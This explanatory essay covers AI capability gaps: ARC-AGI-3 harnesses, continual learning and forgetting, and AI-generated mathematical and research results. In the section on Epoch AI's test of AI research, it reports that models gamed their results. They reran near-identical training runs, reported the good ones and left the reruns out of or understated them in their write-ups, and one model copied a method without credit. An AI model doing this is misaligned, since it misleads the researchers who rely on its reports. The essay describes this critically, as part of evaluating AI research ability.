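OpenAI staff were puzzled by the 7.8% result and found two problems with how ARC Prize had run the test. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted its oldest part.

OpenAI changed two settings that it already used in ChatGPT. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move. The other, compaction, had the model summarise a long history instead of losing the start of it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. The valid comparison is between those two public scores. Because the public games are easier, the 38.3% can't be compared with the 7.8% from hidden games or with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Opus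 5 had just scored, though The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* makes both comparisons.

ARC Prize chose a plain harness because giving every company the same set-up makes comparison fair, and because, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, a real AGI would not need "task-specific external handholding". Custom harnesses can supply a lot of human intelligence. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built one that has a model write its theory of each game as a program, test the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan its moves. High scores on the public games mean little by themselves, as ARC Prize showed by releasing a harness that gets 100% by replaying human moves. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, a 2026 paper describing a similar system,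 acknowledges that only the hidden games can show whether its tools have adapted to the public ones.

The settings OpenAI changed contained nothing about ARC, however, and any of its customers could use them. The Decoder reported that Chollet, responding to OpenAI's results, ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general-purpose settings, provided that testers reported the settings and the cost.

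Since then ARC Prize has published scores from two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model keeps. The provider harness also preserves the model's reasoning between moves, in a form only the provider can read, and compacts long histories. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports scores on hidden games of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider harness. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 to $21 a game.

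### An ability or a memory

Changing either the model or the software while holding the other fixed helps separate their effects. Astra gained 37 points from the provider harness alone, so much of its shortfall came from having nowhere to store its reasoning. But the best OpenAI score under the standard harness, which lacks that extra memory, rose from 0.43% in May to 62.7% in September, so the newer models were clearly better at working out the games.

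Extra thinking helped Astra a great deal with the standard harness, where the model kept losing its earlier thoughts, but hardly at all with the provider harness, where it could build on them. Between medium and maximum effort, its score rose from 38.6% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from 98.4% to 98.6% with the provider harness.

But memory alone was not enough for weaker models. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when researchers at Duke University gave it a harness that let it search its history with code. On another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. Apparently it could work out the rules of the first game but not the second, and searching past moves doesn't help a model that never forms the right hypothesis. Forgetting may explain why Opus 4.7 failed to connect the bucket with the paint, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5.5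 took a game for Breakout.

Good record-keeping can also substitute for insight. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program entered in a preview of ARC-AGI-3 that year. The program learned nothing and only kept a map of every position it had reached and every action it had yet to try. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels, far more than agents based on leading language models. ARC Prize later rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

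Frieder's system for ARC-AGI-3 keeps its memory in ordinary files. Each agent tries a few actions to test a guess about the rules, then records which rules it has confirmed, which it has ruled out, and any scripts worth reusing. These files remain when the context window fills up. The system does not train its weights on the test games, but it scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using one graphics card for nine hours. Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than any single component. One submission also used weights already improved by reinforcement learning, so this isn't a pure case of memory making up for ability.

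Notes, summaries and saved reasoning, all already in commercial products, were enough for games that people finish in minutes, so nobody had to invent a new kind of memory. Success at these games doesn't show that a model can keep learning for months in a job, which is a question about continual learning.

### Moving goalposts

An obvious complaint about the ARC tests is that if every success leads to a new test, it's hard to see what result could ever count in AI's favour. When o3 passed 85% on ARC-AGI-1, though at a higher cost than the contest rules allowed, the organisers said it wasn't AGI and introduced a harder test. When systems improved on that one, the organisers introduced a test made up of games.

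The organisers reply that they never meant any one version to be the final test. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the aim of the series as measuring the "residual gap" between AI and human-level general intelligence, which changes as AI improves. In December 2024, as ARC Prize quoted a year later, Chollet said that we will know AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI".

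The dates support this defence against the charge of changing the rules afterwards. ARC Prize announced its plans for ARC-AGI-2 and admitted the weaknesses of ARC-AGI-1 two weeks before it published the o3 result. When it published the result, Chollet wrote that the test "is not an acid test for AGI" and predicted that o3 might score under 30% on the next version. The released model scored far below 30% on that version.

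In 2019, Chollet suggested that if a program could solve ARC like a human, it could also learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this speculative and warned that it might prove wrong, as earlier hopes for chess had, especially if the puzzles allowed shortcuts. They did, and the tiny networks are counterexamples to his general claim. He was closer to the truth about large models, because the reasoning that raised their ARC scores also made them much better at programming and mathematics. However, people mostly instruct these models in words rather than by demonstration.

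The organisers' later expectations have been less accurate. In December 2025 ARC Prize said it thought ARC-AGI-3 would "require new ideas". A little over five months after the test's release, OpenAI's commercial language model Astra scored 99.9% on it with the help of existing settings. OpenAI may have found something new while training Astra, but it has not announced any such discovery. ARC Prize observed Astra describing the games in logical rules and its own shorthand, much as Zeng and colleagues' harness makes other models do. This fits the organisers' prediction that the best harness ideas would end up inside the models.

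Chollet's criterion makes sense as a necessary condition. If ordinary people can easily learn some cognitive task and a machine can't, the machine doesn't yet have the full range of human abilities, however many earlier tests it has passed. So each version was fair evidence against AGI while machines failed it. But passing one closes only one gap, and the criterion gives no way to count the others. Machines took five years to pass ARC-AGI-1 and less than six months to pass ARC-AGI-3. That may mean that gaps are becoming rare, or that companies now spend far more on closing any published gap. ARC Prize expects to find at least one more and plans a fourth version for early 2027.

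## Learning after deployment and long-term memory

Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge and skill from experience after deployment without losing earlier knowledge. Since 2025 it has probably been the ability that people most often name as missing from AI. A new employee is usually far more useful after six months than in the first week. A language model improves much less over the same period, and mostly through notes that people or software keep for it.

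### Why a deployed model does not learn

Developers stop running the training algorithm when they release a model. A user who types "never order from that supplier again" changes the model's input but not its weights, so the next conversation starts with the same weights. ChatGPT and Claude seem to remember people because the software around them stores text in a database and adds some of it to later conversations. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

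Developers have good reasons to keep the weights fixed. One set can serve millions of customers, which is much cheaper than running a separate copy for each. If every conversation changed the shared copy, one customer's secrets might turn up in another's answers, and malicious users could teach the model to be racist. The computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out at Davos in January 2026 that safety tests would also go out of date, because the model in use would no longer be the one that passed them.

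A model can learn quite well from what is in its context window. It can usually imitate a magazine's house style after seeing a few examples. But the largest windows hold only one or two million tokens, and two million is about 25 novels. An agent that reads code, emails and web pages can use a large part of that on a single task. When the window is full, the software running the agent has to delete something or replace it with a summary. Longer windows also take more computation. A standard model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the comparisons.

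The obvious solution, resuming training on only the new material, can make the model get old questions wrong. Consider a toy model with two weights, whose output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Both weights are 1, so it correctly answers 2 when the inputs are (1, 1). Suppose we then train it to answer 3 when the inputs are (1, 0). The second input is zero, so only $w_1$ affects the error, and training raises it from 1 to 3. The model now answers the new question correctly but answers 4 to the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would have answered both correctly, but training didn't find them because it used only the new data and so didn't penalize errors on the old question.

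More generally, one small training step on new data changes the error on the old data by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and each $\nabla L$ lists how fast an error rises as each weight increases. If reducing the two errors mostly requires moving the weights in opposite directions, the product of the lists is negative and the old error grows. If the errors depend on different weights, the product is close to zero and the old knowledge is kept.

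In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to a number and then to add two, and it lost the first skill while learning the second. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old examples with new ones largely prevents it. In the toy model, this would lead training to 3 and −1. The brain may do something similar. According to a widely held theory, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and the neocortex absorbs them gradually, mixed with older ones. Developers also mix in old data when they update a model, but they have to choose the data, run the training and test the result. They can do this every few months for one shared model, but not every night for each customer.

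### Whether large models still forget

*What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the blog Infinite Faculty, argues that researchers worried too much about forgetting because they studied small networks. Language models are trained in stages, which wouldn't work if each stage wiped out the previous one. In larger networks, learning a new task also tends to disrupt old ones less, partly because different tasks depend more on different weights. Researchers have also found traces of an old task inside networks that can no longer do it, and have restored the skill by retraining only the last layer.

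Transformer mentions some contrary evidence that larger language models may forget more. A larger model usually has more to forget, so both findings could be right.

A network can also lose the ability to learn. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained a network to tell pairs of image categories apart, one pair after another. Its accuracy was as high as 89% on early pairs but fell to 77% on the 2,000th. They kept the network able to learn by using continual backpropagation, which regularly resets a few of the least useful units. Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, now says that the ideas behind this method make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has a commercial interest in the claim, because he has started a company to build machines that learn this way. The 2024 results also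 mainly concern the ability to keep learning, which is a different problem from remembering.

According to the Infinite Faculty essay, the largest remaining gap is that learning one thing does little to help language models learn the next. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns another one faster and may understand the old ones better afterwards. Language models have trained on a huge number of tasks, but they still can't reliably learn an entirely new field as efficiently as that experience would suggest.

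### Patel's editor

In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), host Dwarkesh Patel blamed the lack of continual learning for how little office work AI had taken over. He had probably spent more than a hundred hours getting language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help him write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these short tasks, which involve only language. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing what worked with his audience, but he couldn't find a way to give a model the same sort of feedback and make it last.

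Patel compares prompting to teaching the saxophone by letting a pupil make one attempt and sending her away at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and a new pupil reads the instructions and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions became. Patel found that a model could pick up his taste after he had rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but lost it when the session ended. Summaries kept too little to solve the problem, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid an improvement it had worked out with Patel because its summary left out the reason for it.

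He guessed that if AI progress had stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, understood his preferences as well as a human editor would.

A commenter on the essay argues that people and models differ in degree in how they learn. People at work mostly notice what went well or badly and adjust, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models were worse at judging their own work and needed more examples for each lesson, but both weaknesses were shrinking. The commenter also suggests that simple retraining would probably have solved Patel's podcast problems, and that most agents of the time failed at programming because they got confused before learning on the job could matter.

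Patel's claim is about whether a machine can do a job. The case of Henry Molaison suggests that this is different from whether it can think. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of Molaison's hippocampus to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, but his IQ was still slightly above average. He later had a job mounting cigarette lighters on display cards, and after six months he couldn't describe the work or the place where he did it. He did improve from day to day at tracing a star in a mirror, though he didn't remember doing it before. So a person can reason well without storing new events, but Molaison could not have learned to work as Patel's editor.

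In June, Patel also came close to claiming that learning on the job would be enough for AGI. He thought an AI that could do this might quickly become something like a superintelligence without better algorithms, because its copies could pool what they learned in different jobs. He was more cautious six months later in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He expected companies to release partial versions of continual learning, but thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He also imagined himself in 2030 saying that AGI still needs "X, Y, and Z". Models already had the general understanding and reasoning that he had once thought would be enough.

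The December essay describes a dinner at which a biologist said part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argues that an employer doesn't have to build a training programme every time a person meets such a task, and that a job contains hundreds of them. The biologist's task may be easier than it sounds for a model that accepts pictures, because the laboratory could show it a few dozen labelled slides. But someone would have to keep those slides and supply them each time.

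### A score of zero for memory

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure the gap in October 2025 by scoring two models on ten abilities, each worth up to ten points. The table shows each model's scores and total.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
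| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The storage tests include remembering the name of someone the system met yesterday, summarising the end of a draft novel it read the day before, and formatting a balance sheet to a standard agreed earlier that week. Retrieval is a separate ability, because a model may hold a fact in its weights and still fail to produce it, or invent one instead.

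Equal weights are easy to criticise because they count speed, including how fast a system can draw circles with a mouse, as much as reasoning. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44% and GPT-4 21%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that the total may mislead, since a system with 90% and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They compare intelligence to an engine held back by its weakest part, but adding the scores lets high ones make up for low ones. If the ten scores were multiplied, both models would get zero.

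A well-educated deaf adult would also lose most of the points for hearing, although nobody would doubt that person's general intelligence. The objection is to treating a list of typical human abilities as a definition, so weighting the abilities differently would not fully answer it.

GPT-5's score of 57% is now more than a year old. GPT-5 lost its three reasoning points on working out rules and adapting to feedback, and the leading models' results on ARC suggest that they would earn most of those points. The storage score is harder to update because it depends on whether notes count as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and searchable databases as ways of hiding a weakness. A grader who cared only whether a model could use earlier information, however it was kept, could give the model several points for storage without any change to its weights.

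### Byrnes on imitation

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argued in March 2026 that a model can't learn how to keep learning by imitating a learner. His main example is the program DeepMind built in 2013 to play Atari games. It has one procedure for choosing a move and another for changing its weights based on what happened. The second procedure takes it from random moves to expert play without copying anyone.

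Suppose developers record this program's moves over a million steps as it learns the game Breakout. They train a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to predict those moves, and then freeze its weights. Byrnes thinks the frozen copy could play about as well as the original did during the recording. But he doesn't think it would keep improving over the next ten million moves until it played better than any play in its training data.

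To do that, the copy would have to work out how the original's weights would change over millions of further steps, each of which depends on the one before. Its own weights can't change, so it would have to do this with the temporary numbers it computes while reading. Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could manage it, because it could search through every possible program until it found the original and then run it. But training a transformer searches only through what a transformer can compute. He thinks the only practical way to find out what millions of updates to a large network produce is to carry them out, which means running a learning algorithm and no longer relying on imitation.

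He applies the same reasoning to people. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying an area of mathematics that many people have written about. But he doesn't think it can imitate how Joe learns during that month in a way that would also work for years spent building a field that doesn't yet exist.

Byrnes warns readers not to conclude from this that language models are stupid or that they can't scale to superintelligence. He also expects someone to write a program capable of continual learning sooner or later. He holds some stronger views that the argument about imitation doesn't establish, for example that a model given a textbook on an entirely new science couldn't criticise it or build on it.

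One reply is that frozen models can do some real learning. In 2022 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that a transformer can carry out something like a few training steps in its temporary activations. A model that writes out its reasoning can go further, because it reads its own words back and continues from there. Byrnes thinks that even 10,000 rounds make no difference to his argument, but he gives no proof, and he and those who make this reply disagree about how many rounds a model would need. He also thinks it doesn't matter that developers now train models by reinforcement as well as imitation, because the weights stay fixed afterwards.

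Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2022 that a transformer trained on the histories of other learning programs had learned how to learn. Byrnes suspects that such models mostly pick up tricks from the programs they are trained on. Someone who has watched a friend take 20 tries to beat an opponent in a video game may need only two, without having become a better learner. Byrnes proposes training a model only on recordings made before the original program becomes good, then checking whether the model goes on to outperform everything it saw. He found no clear result of this kind in the papers he read.

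Another reply is to accept the whole argument and have ordinary training code update the model. A company can collect a week of a model's work, train on the useful parts and replace the old weights. This is learning by Byrnes's standard, although he doubts that language models could invent new concepts and train them into themselves this way. ChatGPT as a product has arguably been learning like this since 2022, because OpenAI trains new models partly on how people reacted to earlier ones. But the process is slow, engineers do much of the work, and the models learn mostly about customers in general.

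### Notes as a substitute

The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that good notes could do nearly everything people want from continual learning. After each task, the model would write a few short memories that stay in its context window, such as "this company prefers German". It would also write detailed documentation to disk and look it up when needed.

The essay gives a rough calculation. Suppose the window holds a million tokens, a task needs half of them, and the model adds 1,000 tokens of memories per task. At ten tasks a day, the other half fills up in

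$$\frac{500{,}000}{10 \times 1{,}000} = 50 \text{ days}$$

By the time the memory space fills up, the developer may have released a better model, which could shorten the old memories and might have a larger context window. If the model wrote a tenth as much, the space would last 500 days. But the model has to be very selective. It permanently keeps 1,000 tokens from a task that uses 500,000, and has to know when to look up the rest.

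Writing useful notes is difficult because the model has to predict what information a fresh copy of itself will lack. The essay suggests training this skill directly. One copy does a task and writes notes, other copies use the notes on both similar and unrelated tasks, and the training algorithm rewards the whole group for doing well and penalises long notes. The unrelated tasks teach the copies when to ignore a note. The essay presents this as an untested sketch.

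Byrnes thinks notes are good for information but not for understanding. No set of notes would let a 15-year-old do what the same person could do after 20 years as an expert in some field. This is a strong objection if the model has to gain its expertise on the job. But an experienced editor who joins a new channel already knows how to edit and mostly needs to learn who approves the cuts and which jokes the host hates. If a model already has the general skill, notes may cover much of what it has to learn in its first six months. They would help least with taste and anything else the person giving feedback can't put into words.

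### Moving context into the weights

A model can also learn something in its context window first and then train on what it has learned. In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues described a method of this kind called self-distillation fine-tuning. It uses the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a question together with a worked example or a relevant article, and the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and at each position training compares the probabilities the two would give to every possible next token $v$:

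$$\text{error} = \sum_{v} p_{\text{student}}(v)\, \ln \frac{p_{\text{student}}(v)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(v)}$$

The error is zero when the two agree, so training gradually teaches the student to answer as if it had been given the extra material. The student trains on its own answers instead of copying answers from another source, which changes its existing behaviour less and so reduces forgetting.

In one experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model with 7 billion weights about natural disasters that happened after its original training. Under strict marking, it then answered 89% of questions about them correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary retraining. On questions that used the new facts indirectly, it scored 98%, compared with 80%. In another experiment, it learned three skills in a row and kept the earlier ones, which ordinary retraining partly erased. The method takes more computation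 and works poorly on small models, because it depends on the model's ability to learn from its context.

Three skills are far fewer than an employee learns in six months, and the researchers chose what the model should study. In 2026, other researchers compared eight methods on longer sequences of tasks and found that each type had a weakness. Methods that rewrite the prompt adapted quickly but did worse on later tasks. Self-distillation and similar methods accumulated knowledge steadily but had trouble replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning was best at replacing them, but noisy scores easily disrupted it.

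Google's Nested Learning method, published in November 2025, changes the network itself, giving a model some weights that change quickly and others that change slowly. The test model, HOPE, did better than standard transformers on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that such methods were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". He thinks a system that learned as people do would also have to collect its own training data and work out for itself what problem to solve.

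### Douglas's prediction for 2026

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed. With less than four weeks of the year left, the prediction looks wrong if Douglas meant a widely used model that keeps updating its weights as it works. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, an August 2026 survey by Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, found that memory was still largely external to the model and that repeated retraining still risked catastrophic forgetting. In September, Leiphone's *强化学习大本营新作* described another proposed remedy for forgetting, from a team at the University of Alberta. This evidence is not conclusive, because published research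 can lag behind companies' internal work.

Douglas was closer to right if a satisfying solution only means that a model behaves as though it had learned. Saved reasoning and summaries have clearly improved what frozen models can do, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, expected something like this. He thinks continual learning distracts researchers, and that bigger and better systems will become indistinguishable from human learners without a special solution. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought the field was still three to five big papers away.

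It is hard to say who is closer, because most tests measure what a model can do at the time it is tested. Parth Asawa, a PhD student at Berkeley, complained in a conference talk that people discuss how smart agents are but not how much they learn. A more direct test would give a model and a new employee the same job and feedback, and compare how much each had improved after six months.

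## Producing new ideas

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer planned by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could only do what people knew how to order it to do. Turing discussed this objection in 1950 and asked who could be certain that their own original work didn't grow out of what they had been taught. The modern version of the claim is that AI systems can apply and combine existing ideas but can't come up with new ones. This is hard to test because, as Turing's question suggests, nearly all human ideas build on older ones too. The claim can also mean that machines can't solve open problems, can't invent new methods or concepts, or can't tell which questions are worth asking.

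### Solving, inventing and asking

Someone who solves a stated open problem starts with a description of what would count as an answer. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that it always takes at least five fifth powers to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin had a computer search for exceptions, and it found one:

$$27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5$$

This settled a question almost 200 years old without adding any new concept to mathematics.

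People can use a new method or concept on other problems. Around 1830, Évariste Galois studied the symmetries among the solutions of polynomial equations to work out which equations have solutions that a formula can express. The concept he introduced, the group, later helped scientists classify crystals and particles.

Choosing a good question is also a separate ability. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Anyone can make up a question about points, but work on this one occupied mathematicians for 80 years and produced methods they could use on other problems.

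### The unit distance conjecture

Four points arranged in a square of side one have four pairs at distance one, while a diamond made of two equilateral triangles with sides of one has five. For large numbers of points, Erdős used a square grid. With a spacing of one unit, each point away from the edge has four partners, or points exactly one unit away. With a spacing of a fifth of a unit, it has 12, because its partners can be five steps away in a straight line, or three steps one way and four the other ($3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$). Larger grids with finer, well-chosen spacing give each point more partners, but the number grows extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

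In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture in discrete geometry, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson calls the conjecture one of the field's central open problems.

This result is evidence about solving stated problems, since Erdős had supplied the question. His conjecture is about what happens as the number of points grows without limit, so a search like Lander and Parkin's could not refute it by finding a single set of points. The model needed a general construction and a proof that it works. Whether that also counts as a new method depends on how useful the construction turns out to be for other problems.

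### The Jacobian counterexample

A polynomial map in three dimensions takes three numbers and computes three new ones by addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map sends points that are close enough together to different places. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, implies that such a map sends any two points to different places, however far apart they are.

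In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that he had found a counterexample using the company's model Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*. It turns $(x, y, z)$ into these three numbers:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&(1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\
&y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\
&2x - 3x^2y - x^3z
\end{aligned}
$$

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the points $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$ and $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ both map to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. For the second point, the last formula gives $2 + \tfrac92 - \tfrac{13}{2} = 0$, and the other two formulas are nearly as easy to check.

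The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that checking the counterexample is extremely quick, but that such a map looks "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". The determinant of such a map could have 1,299 non-constant terms, all of which must cancel, but each of the map's three formulas has at most 120 coefficients to adjust.

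Mathematicians explained the map only afterwards. Their explanation starts by multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one to get a cubic. The cubic $(t-1)(t-2)(t-3)$, for example, splits into a linear factor and a quadratic factor in three ways, so three different inputs give the same output. If the linear factor shares no root with the quadratic one, a small change can't turn one way of splitting the cubic into another. The map therefore sends nearby inputs to different outputs but can send distant ones to the same output, as a counterexample must. Surprisingly, a suitable slice of this construction is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can verify that by calculation but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

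This result also solves a stated problem. A person picked the problem, since the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*). The result is weaker evidence that AI can invent concepts, because the ingredients in Tao's explanation are old.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

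The best evidence of invention comes from theoretical computer science. One problem in that field starts with a list of unknowns, each a whole number from 0 to $p-1$, and a list of equations. Each equation fixes the difference between two unknowns, counting round a clock with $p$ hours. If all the equations can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by choosing any value for one unknown and following the equations to the others. If only 99% can hold at once, a single bad equation can make every value derived from it wrong. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that for large enough $p$ it is then NP-hard to satisfy even 1% of the equations. His conjecture implies that the best known approximate methods for many practical problems are also the best possible.

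Proofs in this area use codes to write out information with so much repetition that a checker can catch errors by reading only a few entries. The Hadamard code uses eight entries to encode three bits, and the Long Code uses 256. Earlier attempts to prove Khot's conjecture relied on these two codes and stalled.

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that uses a different code. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, said the proof's construction is completely new, according to Aaronson's October post *The Mathocalypse*. In a later talk abstract, reproduced in Aaronson's *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026), she describes the innovation as "a new code construction" and calls it "Hadamard with a noise test". She also says some ingredients of the proof are of independent interest, including a simple quadratic expression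 that behaves like a linear one. Moshkovitz spent weeks working through the proof with Khot, other specialists and GPT-6 Astra, partly because OpenAI's write-up was hard for people to follow.

The model modified the Hadamard code, which specialists had known for decades, and they had strong reasons to look for such a modification. A sceptic could call this mere combination, but then so is much of what mathematicians admire in one another's work. Anyone who still claims that machines can't invent methods must now mean invention in a stronger sense, perhaps founding a whole new field as Galois did.

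### Who asks the questions

People had posed all three problems decades earlier, or in Khot's case 24 years earlier. In *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and posted solutions or progress on 372. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team said when announcing its 2026 results that frontier AI could now exhaustively work through open problems once they are formalised. Formalising a problem is often a large part of the work.

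These results therefore provide almost no evidence about whether AI can choose questions. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, makes a similar point about his company's Go program. It could beat the world's best players, but he asks whether a machine could have invented the game.

Training a model to choose questions is also hard. A proof checker can score a proof as soon as a model writes it, but the importance of Khot's conjecture became clear only over several years, as other researchers worked out what would follow from it.

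### Rediscovering a training method

AI research requires more of this judgement than proving theorems does, and so far AI has done worse at research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent something that people had recently invented but the models had never seen. Each model got 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, without internet access, to develop a new way of training language models after pretraining that would beat a strong existing method.

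The baseline was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). When a model writes a program that crashes, ordinary reinforcement learning might record only that the attempt failed. SDPO uses the self-distillation described earlier, giving the teacher the error message as extra material. The teacher then assigns a lower probability to the tokens in a faulty line, so training can correct that line instead of penalizing every line equally.

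OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement by a generous assessment, but its method made training much slower. Epoch AI lowered the figure to 15% after accounting for the slowdown and excluding gains that violated the spirit of the task. The remaining improvement apparently came from existing methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 came up with a technique that did not improve performance.

Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting good ones. If luck typically moves a score by about one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points too high. In its reasoning, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own reruns out.

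GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, released before Epoch AI finished the write-up, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of SDPO. It didn't credit SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, so implementing a known idea was also difficult, and a lack of ideas can't explain all of the earlier models' low scores.

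Epoch AI chose the question, so the test is evidence about inventing methods rather than choosing questions. It covers only one invention, and a published success is a high standard because researchers seldom publish failed ideas. Still, the earlier models produced nothing new that worked, despite thousands of hours of computing.

### Research judged by the original authors

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents more freedom. They took the main questions of two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked an agent to write its own paper on each. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when tables of data have changed too much for a model to be reliable. The agents ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and had six days,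 $3,000 of model use, further credits for experiments and full access to the web. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version as if for the conference.

Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of hours of experiments on graphics chips. Both reviewers said that the initial hypotheses resembled their own first ideas, and the personas paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality, its best mark for any aspect.

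The agents went wrong in deciding what to do with their ideas. They started with the most ambitious hypotheses, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them within ten hours. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When the other agent's first few attempts failed, it concluded that no method of that type would work, which one reviewer called "a huge leap". AI reviewers spotted many of the same faults, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. They finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

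Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the versions they were judging. They may also have preferred their own approaches. But Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol. The humans chose the main question, so the results are mostly about choosing smaller questions, which a researcher has to do every few hours when deciding what experiment to run next.

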